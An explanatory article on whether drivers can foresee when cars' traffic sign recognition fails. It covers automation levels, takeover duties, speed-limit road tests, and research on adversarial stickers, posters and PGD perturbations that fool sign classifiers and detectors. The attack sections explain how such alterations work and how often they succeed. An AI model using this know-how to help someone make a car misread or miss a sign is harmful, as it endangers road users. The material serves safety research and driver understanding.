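# Do drivers know when automated road-sign recognition will fail?

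## The question and the cars it concerns

Traffic sign recognition finds road signs in a car's camera images and assigns each one a type, such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". Many cars with automated driving features use it. Most of those cars also need a human driver, who has to take back control when the automation cannot handle a situation. Since about 2021, a handful of research groups have studied whether drivers can tell when that will happen.

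Suppose a car is driving itself towards a junction with a stop sign, and a sticker under the word "STOP" makes the sign read "Stop Eating Animals". The driver still recognises the sign easily. The car's software may recognise it too, or it may mistake it for another type of sign or miss it, and the car may carry on into the junction. The driver can still brake, but one who has never heard that a sticker could affect the software has no particular reason to be ready to do so.

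Garcia, Mishler and colleagues, in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems* (2022), mention that sticker as an everyday example of an altered sign. Their own survey instead used a stop sign covered with a multicoloured film, whose pattern an algorithm had generated to defeat sign-reading software. They asked, "are typical human drivers aware of the AI capabilities and vulnerabilities?" The "AI" here is the computer vision that recognises the sign.

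Garcia and colleagues argued that the question matters for safety. An alteration that fools software usually leaves the sign legible to people, so a driver who steps in promptly can keep the car safe. To do that, the driver has to foresee that the software might fail, which requires knowing something about what it is bad at. Engineers had published plenty on how well software classifies altered images, but Garcia and colleagues found little research on what drivers believe about it. They also wanted the answer as groundwork for deciding what to explain to drivers and how.

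The weak part of that argument is the claim that a driver must foresee the failure. A driver might brake simply because the car is not slowing down, without thinking about stickers at all. How useful foresight is depends a good deal on what the car does when it reads a sign and what the driver is supposed to be doing at the time.

### What cars do with a sign

In the simplest use of automated road-sign recognition, a camera picks up a speed limit sign, software classifies it, the number appears on the dashboard, and the driver decides what to do. At higher levels of automation, the car also responds to the sign. Carlton and Eshete (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition*, define the function broadly enough to cover this whole range. In the usual sequence they describe, the software adjusts or separates the colours in the camera image, picks out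 regions where a sign might be, and passes them to a trained model (a classifier) that assigns each one a type.

Some cars go beyond displaying the recognised sign on the dashboard but are not fully automated. They may feed the recognised speed limit into cruise control, so that the car speeds up or slows down when the limit changes, or they may stop at junctions. Carlton and Eshete's illustrations include Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control on the Model Y.

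The same mistake has very different consequences in these cars. If the software reads a 50 sign as 80 and only displays the result, the driver sees a wrong number and may well ignore it. If cruise control acts on the reading, the car accelerates and the driver has to notice and undo it. A missed stop sign is worse still, because the only evidence of the error is that the car doesn't slow down, and for perhaps a couple of seconds the driver can't tell whether it is still going to brake.

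### What the driver has to do at Level 2 and Level 3

Engineers, regulators and most researchers classify driving automation using a scale from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, published by SAE International, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries. The scale runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, where the car can drive itself on any road that a typically skilled human could manage. A dashboard display of speed limits does not raise a car above Level 0, since it only informs the driver. At Levels 4 and 5, the person in the car is a passenger and never needs to take over. Only Levels 2 and 3 involve a car that steers and controls its own speed while a human has to be ready to drive.

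| | Level 2, "partial driving automation" | Level 3, "conditional driving automation" |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and controls speed | The car | The car |
| Who is responsible for recognising signs and other events | The driver, with limited help from the car | The car |
| The driver's duty while the feature is on | Supervise it throughout and correct it at once when necessary | Stay able to drive, and respond to a request from the car or to an obvious fault |
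| Use outside the conditions the maker designed it for | The driver judges whether to use it | The car must prevent it |

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, summarizes Level 2 in *Levels of Automation* as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, the system drives and the human must be available to take over on request. SAE International (2021) likewise states in a chart for the public that a Level 2 driver "must constantly supervise," even with feet off the pedals.

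The change from Level 2 to Level 3 makes a large difference for road signs. SAE International counts traffic signs among the events that a human or machine must detect, classify and respond to. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for this. SAE acknowledges in its standard that a Level 2 feature will meet events it cannot recognise, and it does not count a momentary lapse as a "system failure" if a design limit caused it. So a Level 2 car that drives past a stop sign it was never built to handle has not had a system failure under the standard.

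At Level 3 the car does all the driving, within limits such as a type of road, a top speed or fair weather. The human becomes what SAE International calls a "fallback-ready user", who need not watch the road but must be "receptive". A receptive driver notices an alert from the car as people notice a ringing telephone, without having watched for it. The driver must also react to a fault that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre pulling the car to one side. The driver need not notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror, because this is hard to spot and doesn't affect how the car drives itself.

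A misread road sign can matter as much as a faulty tyre, but from the driver's seat it can be as easy to miss as a faulty mirror, especially if the driver is watching a film. A driver at Level 3 who doesn't notice the error has arguably done nothing wrong.

A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, not to the car. Someone can drive to the motorway by hand, switch to a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam, and return to Level 2 or manual driving at the exit, with different duties each time. Makers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no test could determine the level. A driver who knows the level therefore knows who is supposed to read the signs, but not how well the car reads them. The standard points to sources such as the owner's manual for that information.

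The public does seem to have some interest in this information. In a survey by Carlton and Eshete, 64.2% of respondents wanted to understand all the AI risks of sign recognition, and 57.2% said that product specifications would make them more comfortable with adopting it. But saying this in a survey takes little effort, so the figures may overstate people's interest.

### Takeovers, with and without a request

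In a takeover, the driver resumes control from the automation, either because the car requests it or because the driver decides to.

Requested takeovers belong to Level 3. When the car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, or detects a fault in itself, it issues what SAE International calls a "request to intervene" (psychologists usually say "takeover request"). The car then has to keep driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 feature, Drive Pilot, works this way. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, dedicated sensors check for conditions that interfere with the car's view of the road. If they find any, Drive Pilot will not switch on or, if it is already running, prompts the driver to take over.

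An unprompted takeover has no such signal. Drivers normally correct a Level 2 feature this way, for example by braking when they see the car closing on the vehicle ahead in a bend. Level 3 drivers may do the same. A Level 3 feature must switch off immediately when the driver wants it off, and the definition in StandardLand's *Level 3 ADS* allows a user to intervene on a request, because of a system failure, or for "other reasons". However, the driver is not obliged to look out for such reasons.

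In most versions of the story, a car that misreads a stop sign with a sticker on it gives the driver no warning. A car can detect fog and ask the driver to take over. But if the software misclassifies a sign without registering any difficulty, the car makes no request, and only a driver who was watching and understood what was about to happen can step in. At Level 2 the driver should at least be watching. Phil Koopman, who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, says in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that Level 2 depends on the supervising human being able to intervene effectively when it counts, which he calls "easier said than done". He adds that drivers who believe their car is more automated than it is may not see why they have to pay attention continuously.

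### Which of these cars are on the road

Most systems in production go no higher than Level 2. Level 3 has had a much thinner existence, and in 2026 it got thinner.

Mercedes-Benz was the first maker to offer a Level 3 system in the United States, introducing Drive Pilot in late 2023 on two expensive saloons, the S-Class and the electric EQS, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* (2026) reports that it was the only such system American drivers could get. Drivers could look away from the road, but only in limited places and at limited speeds. The company told Carscoops that the system ran at up to 95 km/h on highways in Germany and up to 60 km/h in the United States. In June 2025, a software update for customers' cars made Drive Pilot available in more situations,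 including certain construction zones (Mercedes-Benz USA, 2025).

electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) reported on 12 January that Mercedes-Benz had paused Drive Pilot, its eyes-off Level 3 system. The revised S-Class came without it, and EVMagz expected the updated EQS to lose it later in the year. TechSpot attributes the pause to rising costs, limited usefulness and changes among suppliers. Mercedes-Benz representatives told WardsAuto that engineers are working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), and on a driverless Level 4 system already in road trials in Abu Dhabi. Some older cars with Drive Pilot are presumably still in use.

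In the meantime, American buyers of that car get a system called "Level 2++". No such level exists. SAE International rules out fractional and qualified levels because they blur who is responsible for what, and one of the people behind the standard told SAE's own magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), "There are no in-betweens!" A Level 2++ car may well steer better, and in more places, than an older Level 2 car, but its driver has the same duty to supervise, although the name suggests otherwise.

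Garcia and colleagues framed their 2022 study around Level 3 because a Level 3 driver may have to take over when the system fails or is about to fail. This was a reasonable way to look ahead, but it doesn't suit stop signs well. The typical Level 3 feature in the SAE standard handles traffic jams on motorways, and Drive Pilot was also a highway system. Stop signs are rare on motorways and are mostly found in towns and on country roads, where a car that steers itself is far more likely to be at Level 2 and the driver should be watching anyway. Speed limit signs, however, are found on both kinds of road.

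The follow-up study, *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025), fits the present market better. It covers Levels 2 to 5 and eleven types of sign, including speed limits. The study distinguishes Level 2 drivers, who must pay attention all the time, from Level 3 drivers, who must respond when prompted, and argues that both need to foresee failures to take over in time. This is convincing for Level 2, but the standard doesn't require Level 3 drivers to foresee failures.

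In both studies, though, participants responded to a statement about how "the current AI technology" would interpret a picture of a sign, not about a car at a particular level of automation. The researchers deliberately let each participant decide what "the current AI technology" meant.

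## When sign recognition succeeds and when it fails

Whether drivers are right about "the current AI technology" depends on how well it reads signs, and no single figure measures that. Cars on sale get a fair number of ordinary speed limits wrong. But when researchers tested four recent cars with altered signs that make software fail in the laboratory, most of the signs had no effect.

### From a camera image to a sign type

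A car's camera records a whole street, and a road sign may take up a tiny part of the picture. The software draws boxes around regions likely to contain a sign. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes a classifier, which only labels images, from a detector, which has to find the boxes in a full scene and label them. A detector's boxes rarely fit exactly. Detectors also do worse on signs that are small in the image, so a car may not detect a sign until it is fairly close.

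Once there is a box, the classifier gives its contents a score for every sign type in its list. Suppose the list has only three types, and a picture of a stop sign produces these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Sign type | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4.0 | 84.4% |
| Speed limit 45 | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Yield | 1.0 | 4.2% |

The software calculates the shares by raising the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The type with the largest share becomes the label, here "stop". It would still be "stop" at 40%, as long as neither of the others had more. A classifier like this always assigns one of its types, even if the box contains a pizza advertisement, unless its makers have added a "none of these" option. It can also give a wrong answer a very large share, so the 84.4% is not the chance that the answer is right.

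A moving car takes many pictures of the same sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) expected a car to classify one frame in every few and take a majority vote. If seven of ten classified frames came out as "stop" and three as "speed limit 45", the car would treat the sign as a stop sign.

Some commercial systems also store the signs they detect. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) parked four recent cars, placed a sign in view of each for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, because they had stored its type and position and cleared the record only after passing the spot. In all the cars that could read speed limits,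 a new limit appeared on the display only as the car passed the sign. This timing is sensible because the limit doesn't apply earlier, but it leaves the driver no chance to check the reading in advance.

Many cars also use a digital map. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and up-to-date maps as the most reliable arrangement. It gives numerical speed limit signs at the roadside precedence over anything stored in the car. A map can supply the missing information when the camera misses a sign, but it can also be out of date and is unlikely to include roadworks that began last night.

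### Ordinary failures

The best figures for cars on sale concern speed limits, because European law requires a function that depends on them. This function, intelligent speed assistance (ISA), shows drivers the current limit and either warns them when they exceed it or holds the car's speed down. Every new car sold in the EU has needed it since 7 July 2024. According to the RAC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, British law did not require ISA at that time, but the motoring organisation expected makers to leave it in cars sold in Britain.

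The European Commission requires an ISA system to determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a road test, and for at least 80% of the distance on each type of road: urban streets, non-urban roads, and motorways or similar. The system has up to two seconds after passing a sign to determine the new limit.

This requirement covers only good conditions, so a car could comply even if it misread every snow-covered sign. The sign must follow the national standard, including the rules on placement. It must have no significant damage, such as fading, bending, cracking or vandalism, and no part of it may be covered by foliage, snow or dirt. The camera needs a clear view for at least one second, without blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain or snow.

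The exclusions are also a list of what goes wrong. Fading reduces the contrast between the digits and the background. Snow can cover the part of a digit that distinguishes a 50 from an 80, and low sun can wash out the whole image. Temporary limits cause problems because the permanent sign may still be standing nearby, perhaps half covered, while the map still holds the old limit. The Commission also mentions missing and misplaced signs, and junctions whose layout is hard even for drivers to make out.

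Sometimes the car reads a sign correctly and still gets the speed limit wrong. A camera on a main road may pick up the 30 sign at the entrance to a side road. Some lorries have a sticker on the back that shows the lorry's own top speed and looks much like a speed limit sign, and a car behind may take that number as the limit. A driver who thinks recognition fails only when signs are dirty or damaged would not expect these errors.

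Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, published road-test results in June 2026 that give some idea of how often the displayed limit is wrong. Its staff drove three cars a little over 4,500 miles on a wide variety of roads. They worked out accuracy over distance, as the EU does, and also recorded whether each car showed the right limit whenever the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the figures for all three cars:

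| Car | Correct limit, share of distance | Correct limit, share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars beat the EU's 90% threshold overall, but the MG was wrong at about one change of limit in four. The overall score is measured by distance, so an error barely lowers it if the car soon corrects itself. Suppose a 100 km route has 20 changes of limit, and a car gets five of them wrong but recovers after 1.5 km each time. It shows the wrong limit for 7.5 km, so it scores 92.5% by distance but 75% by changes. The score by changes is more useful to a driver, who needs the information most when the limit changes, which is also when cruise control acts on it. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that the testers ignored delays of up to two seconds, so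 slow displays do not account for the errors.

The size of the error varied too. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually out by 10 mph, while the BMW was wrong less often but by much more. All three cars sometimes displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports Thatcham's warning that such a reading can make adaptive cruise control brake or accelerate harshly. A "40" in place of a "30" is much easier for a driver to miss than an obvious error such as "100" in a village.

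Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars. The percentages also describe the displayed number, which can come from the camera, the map or both, so a wrong number doesn't prove that the camera misread a sign. Press reports of the test don't break the errors down by cause, apart from Al-Ani's remark that the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and weaker map data in the countryside, so it is unclear how much a faded sign or a low sun adds to the error rate. The test didn't cover stop signs.

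Euro NCAP (2024), which rates the safety of new cars, proposed counting changes as well in a draft protocol. The test would cover at least 2,000 km of public roads in several countries, by day and night, and a car would earn points for exceeding 80% by distance and 80% by event. The MG would miss the points for events on Thatcham's figures. Euro NCAP's earlier assessment, which Autocar describes as a 60-mile drive plus track tests, had rated the MG's speed assistance "adequate".

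The car does not warn the driver about most of these mistakes. The European Commission requires a warning light when an ISA system detects a fault in itself, including a blocked camera, and a question mark beside any limit that the system has only assumed. If the system misreads a sign with high confidence, neither appears, because it has not detected an error.

### Alterations aimed at the software

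Snow and fading change a sign's appearance by accident, whereas somebody creates an adversarial image by deliberately altering it so that a classifier gets it wrong but people still recognise it.

The invented scores above show how a small change might do this. "Stop" leads "speed limit 45" by 4.0 to 2.0. The classifier receives the picture as a list of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each point, so a picture of 32 by 32 points in three colours has 3,072 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single step, far too little for anyone to notice, widens or narrows the gap between the two scores by 0.001. One such change wouldn't alter the label. But someone who can work out which direction narrows the gap for each number can change all 3,072 that way, which shifts the gap by about 3.1 and changes the label to "speed limit 45".

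Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If each number is raised or lowered at random, roughly half the changes narrow the gap and half widen it, so the gap typically moves by only about 0.06 (0.001 times the square root of 3,072). Real classifiers are more complicated than a simple sum, but they behave enough like one under small changes for the argument to hold. A classifier can therefore label a visibly grainy picture correctly but mislabel one altered by a much fainter pattern chosen for that classifier.

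Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for finding such patterns. It makes a series of small adjustments that increase the classifier's error while keeping the total change at every point below a fixed limit. With a low limit, most people can't tell the result from the original. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes such changes as imperceptible to human eyes but able to cause false predictions.

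A PGD attack normally alters the image file after the camera has taken the picture, so an attacker would need access to the image data inside a passing car. Putting the same faint pattern on a real sign is unlikely to work well. Eykholt and colleagues point out that the camera may miss such small changes, that printers do not reproduce colours exactly, and that the distance and angle keep changing as a car approaches. A physical attack, which alters the sign itself, needs larger changes, such as stickers or a poster over the whole sign.

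People can usually see physical alterations to a sign, unlike the changes in a PGD image. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that additions to road signs are very noticeable because signs have plain, uniform faces. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes altered stop signs that fooled a detector, and predicts that people would probably notice the alterations but not be misled about the sign. But a driver who notices a sticker may take it for ordinary vandalism and think nothing of it. Eykholt and colleagues shaped some of their stickers to look like graffiti because people expect graffiti and ignore it.

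### The stop sign experiments of Eykholt and colleagues

Eykholt and colleagues ran the best-known tests of physical attacks on road signs. They built two research classifiers. LISA-CNN, trained on photographs of American signs, sorted signs into 17 types and was right on 91% of its test pictures. GTSRB-CNN was trained on a German collection, with American stop signs in place of the German ones, and was right on 95.7%. The team had full access to both classifiers when designing the alterations to the signs.

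The main alterations were a poster that looked like a slightly faded stop sign, graffiti-style stickers, and black and white stickers that resembled abstract art. For the stationary tests, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the moving tests, they fixed a phone camera to a car, drove towards the sign from about 250 feet at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. They counted a success only if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen beforehand and had also read an unaltered sign correctly under the same conditions.

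| Alteration | Classifier | Chosen wrong answer | Success, stationary | Success, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers on stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.67% | Not tested |
| Abstract stickers on stop sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers on stop sign | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |
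| Faded arrow on right-turn sign | LISA-CNN | Stop | 73.33% | Not tested |

LISA-CNN read every unaltered stop sign correctly in these tests, so the alterations caused the errors. The success rates understate the failures because they count only the intended wrong label. The classifier labelled the right-turn sign "yield" or "added lane" in the four photographs where it did not label it "stop". Some results were close. From 5 feet straight ahead, the classifier still labelled the stop sign with graffiti stickers "stop", giving that label 40% and "speed limit 45" 27%.

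Later tests of the same classifier gave similar results. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) repeated the abstract sticker attack on LISA-CNN with new photographs. The classifier read every intact sign correctly but misread every altered one, giving the attacker's chosen wrong answer 95.6% of the time. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) reports that even a well-placed plain black or white sticker could make LISA-CNN misread Street View images of signs, in some cases assigning the wrong type a share of 90%.

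These results may overstate how easily altered signs fool LISA-CNN. In the main experiments, Eykholt and colleagues cropped each picture to the sign by hand, so the classifier never had to find it. When they cropped more loosely, the abstract stickers produced the chosen wrong answer 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Counting any wrong answer, LISA-CNN still failed 90% of the time and GTSRB-CNN 100%.

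### Do the results carry over to cars?

Lu and colleagues thought the hand-cropped pictures undermined the result as evidence about cars. They ran the photographs and videos of the altered stop signs through two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which locate signs without manual cropping. Both detected the altered stop signs about as well as unaltered ones.

Lu and colleagues suggested several reasons why altered signs fooled classifiers but not detectors. Cropping a picture closely around the sign and resizing it removes most of the variation in distance and angle that a pattern would have to withstand on the road. The research classifiers used pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had fewer pixels to change. A detector's boxes never fit a sign exactly, so the pattern falls in a slightly different place within the box each time, which may disrupt it. Lu and colleagues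 claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical alteration that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Researchers soon found ways to fool detectors. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The original alterations were too weak for detectors, but new posters and stickers made a detector ignore a stop sign altogether. *ShapeShifter* reported fooling the detector Faster R-CNN the same year. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs. Lu and colleagues were right about the signs they tested, and right that detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, but their reassuring result did not hold for these later attacks.

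Commercial cars also have a memory, perhaps a map, and software that outsiders cannot inspect. Wang and colleagues tested how well these protect against altered signs. They borrowed or rented four cars from popular brands, model years 2023 or 2024, and did not disclose the exact models. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits. One could read both, so there were five pairings of car and sign. The researchers reproduced three published methods for making a sign undetectable, including one by Eykholt and colleagues. They designed each alteration against two publicly available detectors because they could not inspect the cars' own software.

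That gave 30 combinations. In 28 of them the car displayed the sign correctly in all three runs, and in the other two it failed in all three. Both failures involved the same car's stop sign function, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The alterations had an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when alterations made for one research model were tested on another. One of the three methods had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but did not fool any of the four cars here.

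The 6.67% average, however, hides differences between signs and between cars. None of the altered speed limit signs fooled any car. Only two cars could read stop signs at all. One recognized all six altered versions, while the other missed two of them every time, so the average understates that car's failure rate on altered stop signs.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory explains much of the low success rate. To hide a sign, an alteration has to work every time the car could otherwise detect and store it. If it works half the time and the car has five such chances, the probability of hiding the sign throughout is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. When Wang and colleagues recalculated results this way for Eykholt and colleagues' method, using a detector that the attacker knew fully, the average success rate fell from 56.8% per frame to an estimated 6.6% per sign.

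By contrast, memory makes it easier to get a car to register a fake sign. The car has to recognise the sign only once, and with the same numbers there is a 97% chance that it will. Presumably an accidental error, such as a brief misreading of a sticker on a lorry, can persist in the same way.

Memory can't be the full explanation, though, because the car without a memory resisted every altered stop sign and the car that failed had one. The makers' training data or extra checks may matter just as much.

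The test conditions also made signs easier to detect. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. At that speed a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres and has many chances to detect a sign. At 30 mph it takes less than four seconds, so by the team's own reasoning an alteration should be more likely to hide the sign. The team estimates that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts the total sales of five brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

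Researchers in 2026 have also been studying whether printed words in the camera's view can mislead vision-language models, which process text and images together. Some developers want to use these models for driving.

### What a driver should expect of a sign

A well-informed driver should expect the car to read an intact sign correctly most of the time, but to make enough errors that its readings need checking. By Thatcham's figures, the car gets between one in ten and one in four changes of speed limit wrong, depending on the model. There is much less evidence on stop signs. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the two cars that could read stop signs detected the unaltered one every time, but only over six runs at walking pace in good light.

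The car's reading of a sign deserves less confidence when the sign is worn, dirty or half-covered, or is seen in fog or against a low sun. The European rule does not require a correct reading in these conditions. Drivers can't quantify the extra risk, but they don't really need to, because it is reasonable to assume that the car may get a sign wrong if a person would find it hard to read.

That rule of thumb doesn't hold for deliberately altered signs, which the car may fail to recognize even when the driver can read them easily. It is reasonable to expect that the car will probably read such a sign but might fail, and that if it fails once, it may well fail every time. Research on drivers has used 0% accuracy as a benchmark for altered signs, but that expectation of certain failure fits a research classifier like LISA-CNN far better than it fits the cars that Wang and colleagues tested.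 Drivers also can't tell by looking whether a sticker is a prank or a calculated attack, or whether their car is vulnerable to it.

Deliberate attacks are an elaborate way to cause a common problem. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, and that wind sometimes blows signs down. A driver who is ready for the car to miss a sign doesn't need to know why it did.

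## What counts as knowing, and how to measure it

Researchers may mean any of five things when they ask whether drivers are "aware" of what sign recognition can and cannot do. A driver can have each kind of awareness without having the next.

1. Having heard that cars use AI to read signs. Someone may know this from an advertisement and cheerfully admit to having no idea how it works.
2. Feeling that one understands the technology. An owner who has driven the same car for three years may feel this strongly, yet never have heard that a sticker can make software misread a sign.
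3. Knowing that specially designed alterations can fool the software. A driver who once read about this may still pass a stop sign with black and white stickers on it and see only vandalism.
4. Recognising that a particular sign carries such an alteration. A computer science student might identify the stickers correctly, expect the car to miss the sign, and be wrong because this car reads it without difficulty.
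5. Predicting what the system will do with that sign.

A driver at a junction needs the prediction, which doesn't depend on the other four. A commuter whose car missed the same stop sign on Monday and Tuesday can reasonably guess that it will miss it again on Wednesday, even without knowing that the car uses AI.

The easiest things to measure with a questionnaire are whether people have heard of AI and whether they feel they understand it. In their 2022 survey, Garcia and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that detecting road signs requires AI, and that they had "a basic understanding of the concepts and technology that allow AI to work". Ten other statements tested whether they knew which products need AI, from chatbots to electric toothbrushes. Self-rated understanding had no significant correlation with knowledge. The coefficients ran from −0.15 to 0.14, where 0 means no relationship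 and 1 a perfect match. People who had come across AI more often rated their understanding higher. The knowledge test was limited, because knowing that a toothbrush works without AI has little to do with knowing when a classifier fails. Still, the result is a reason not to treat people's self-rated understanding of AI as evidence that they understand it.

### Knowledge, trust and reliance

Knowing what a car will do, trusting it and relying on it are three different things. Lee and See (2004) draw this distinction in *Trust in Automation*, a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little. Beliefs are the information a person has about the automation. Trust is an attitude based on those beliefs, in which the person expects the automation to help achieve a goal even though the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that follows. A driver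 approaching a stop sign may believe that the car reads nearly all stop signs, trust it to read this one, and leave the braking to it.

Drivers' actions often don't match their trust in the car. Lee and See point out that workload, self-confidence and lack of time also affect what people do, whatever their level of trust. A driver who distrusts the car may still fail to brake because a child is shouting in the back seat, while one who trusts it completely may keep a foot over the brake because the manual says to. So a questionnaire about trust doesn't show what drivers know, and a record of when they braked doesn't show it on its own.

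People can rely on automation too much or too little. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well it performs. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. They also describe resolution, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability. A driver with poor resolution trusts the car almost as much at a sign it nearly always misreads as at one it nearly always gets right. Trust can also be more or less specific. One driver may have the same level of trust in everything the car does, while another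 trusts it to keep in lane but not to read signs, or to read signs on a clear morning but not in fog.

Calibration is hard to measure with a trust questionnaire because the trust score and the car's accuracy have no common unit. If a driver scores 5 out of 7 and the car reads 96% of signs correctly, we can't tell whether the driver trusts it too much. Asking drivers what share of signs they expect the car to read correctly solves this, although strictly it measures their belief about the car rather than their trust in it.

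### Why being right on average is not enough

Suppose a car passes 100 signs. Ninety-five are intact, and the car reads all of them correctly. The other five carry alterations, and the car misreads four of those. Here is how three drivers with simple expectations would do:

| What the driver expects | Correct predictions | Failures foreseen | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at every sign | 96 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
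| Failure at every altered sign | 99 of 100 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Failure at every sign | 4 of 100 | 4 of 4 | 96 |

A driver who always expects sign recognition to succeed is right 96% of the time and so seems well informed, but is unprepared for every failure. Expecting failure at altered signs would add only three correct predictions, but the driver would then foresee every failure.

The same thing happens if drivers answer in percentages. If a driver gives every sign a 96% chance, their average confidence equals the car's success rate. This driver is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which four signs the car will misread. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, using "calibration" for knowing the average error rate and "discrimination" for knowing which particular answers are errors.

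Discrimination helps more than average confidence in a takeover, because the driver has to act at one particular junction. Average confidence may affect how closely someone watches the road overall. The driver who expects failure everywhere would be ready for all four, but only through the constant vigilance that Level 2 requires of every driver, whatever they know about sign recognition.

The invented car misreads 80% of altered signs, a rate closer to that of a research classifier than to those of the cars Wang and colleagues tested. If it instead misread only one of the five altered signs, the driver who always expects success would be right 99 times, and the driver who expects failure at every altered sign would be right 96 times. Counting correct predictions would then rank the second driver as less knowledgeable, even though only that driver was ready for the failure. When failures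 are rare, drivers score well on this measure mostly by expecting success.

### What an agreement rating can show

In the 2022 survey, people rated their agreement with statements about current AI technology from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), rather than giving predictions in percentages.

Ratings like these are useful for comparisons. If the same people agree more strongly when the sign is clean than when it is altered, they evidently think the software is more likely to recognize the clean one, which is a rough kind of discrimination. Ratings can also show that one group is more optimistic than another, or that optimism correlates with trust.

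A rating is not a probability, however. Two people may both think the software has a 70% chance of reading a sign, but one chooses "strongly agree" because success is much likelier than failure, while the other chooses "somewhat agree" because a 30% risk seems large. Two people may also both choose "somewhat agree" when one puts the chance at 60% and the other puts it at 95% but has little faith in their own judgement. "Neither agree nor disagree" can mean that someone thinks the chance is even or that they have no idea.

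Averaging the ratings doesn't remove the ambiguity. An average of 4 on a five-point scale could be read as 80%, because it is four fifths of the maximum, or as 75%, because the scale starts at 1 and 4 is three quarters of the way up. Nobody gave either figure as a forecast. An average of 3 could come from a group where everyone is undecided or from one split between people certain of success and people certain of failure.

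Ratings can show overestimation without any conversion when a system never reads a sign correctly, because anyone who agrees that it will is too optimistic, whatever "somewhat agree" means to them. For a sign that the software reads correctly 60% of the time, "somewhat agree" might be too high, too low or about right. Garcia and colleagues chose only images with reported accuracies of 100% or 0%, and acknowledged that they therefore couldn't draw conclusions about accuracies in between.

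Even when a system scored 0%, the argument applies only to that system, so it doesn't cover a respondent who was picturing a recent car on sale.

### What a direct test would need

To find out whether drivers can foresee failures, researchers would have to test a particular system several times on each sign, in the conditions the drivers will see, and record the results. The signs should cover a range of success rates, including intermediate ones. Drivers would estimate, as a percentage, the chance that the system reads each sign correctly. The researchers would then need to score these estimates for calibration and discrimination separately.

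Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test with language models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The researchers knew which answers were right, and had picked questions so that the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, ranged from low to high.

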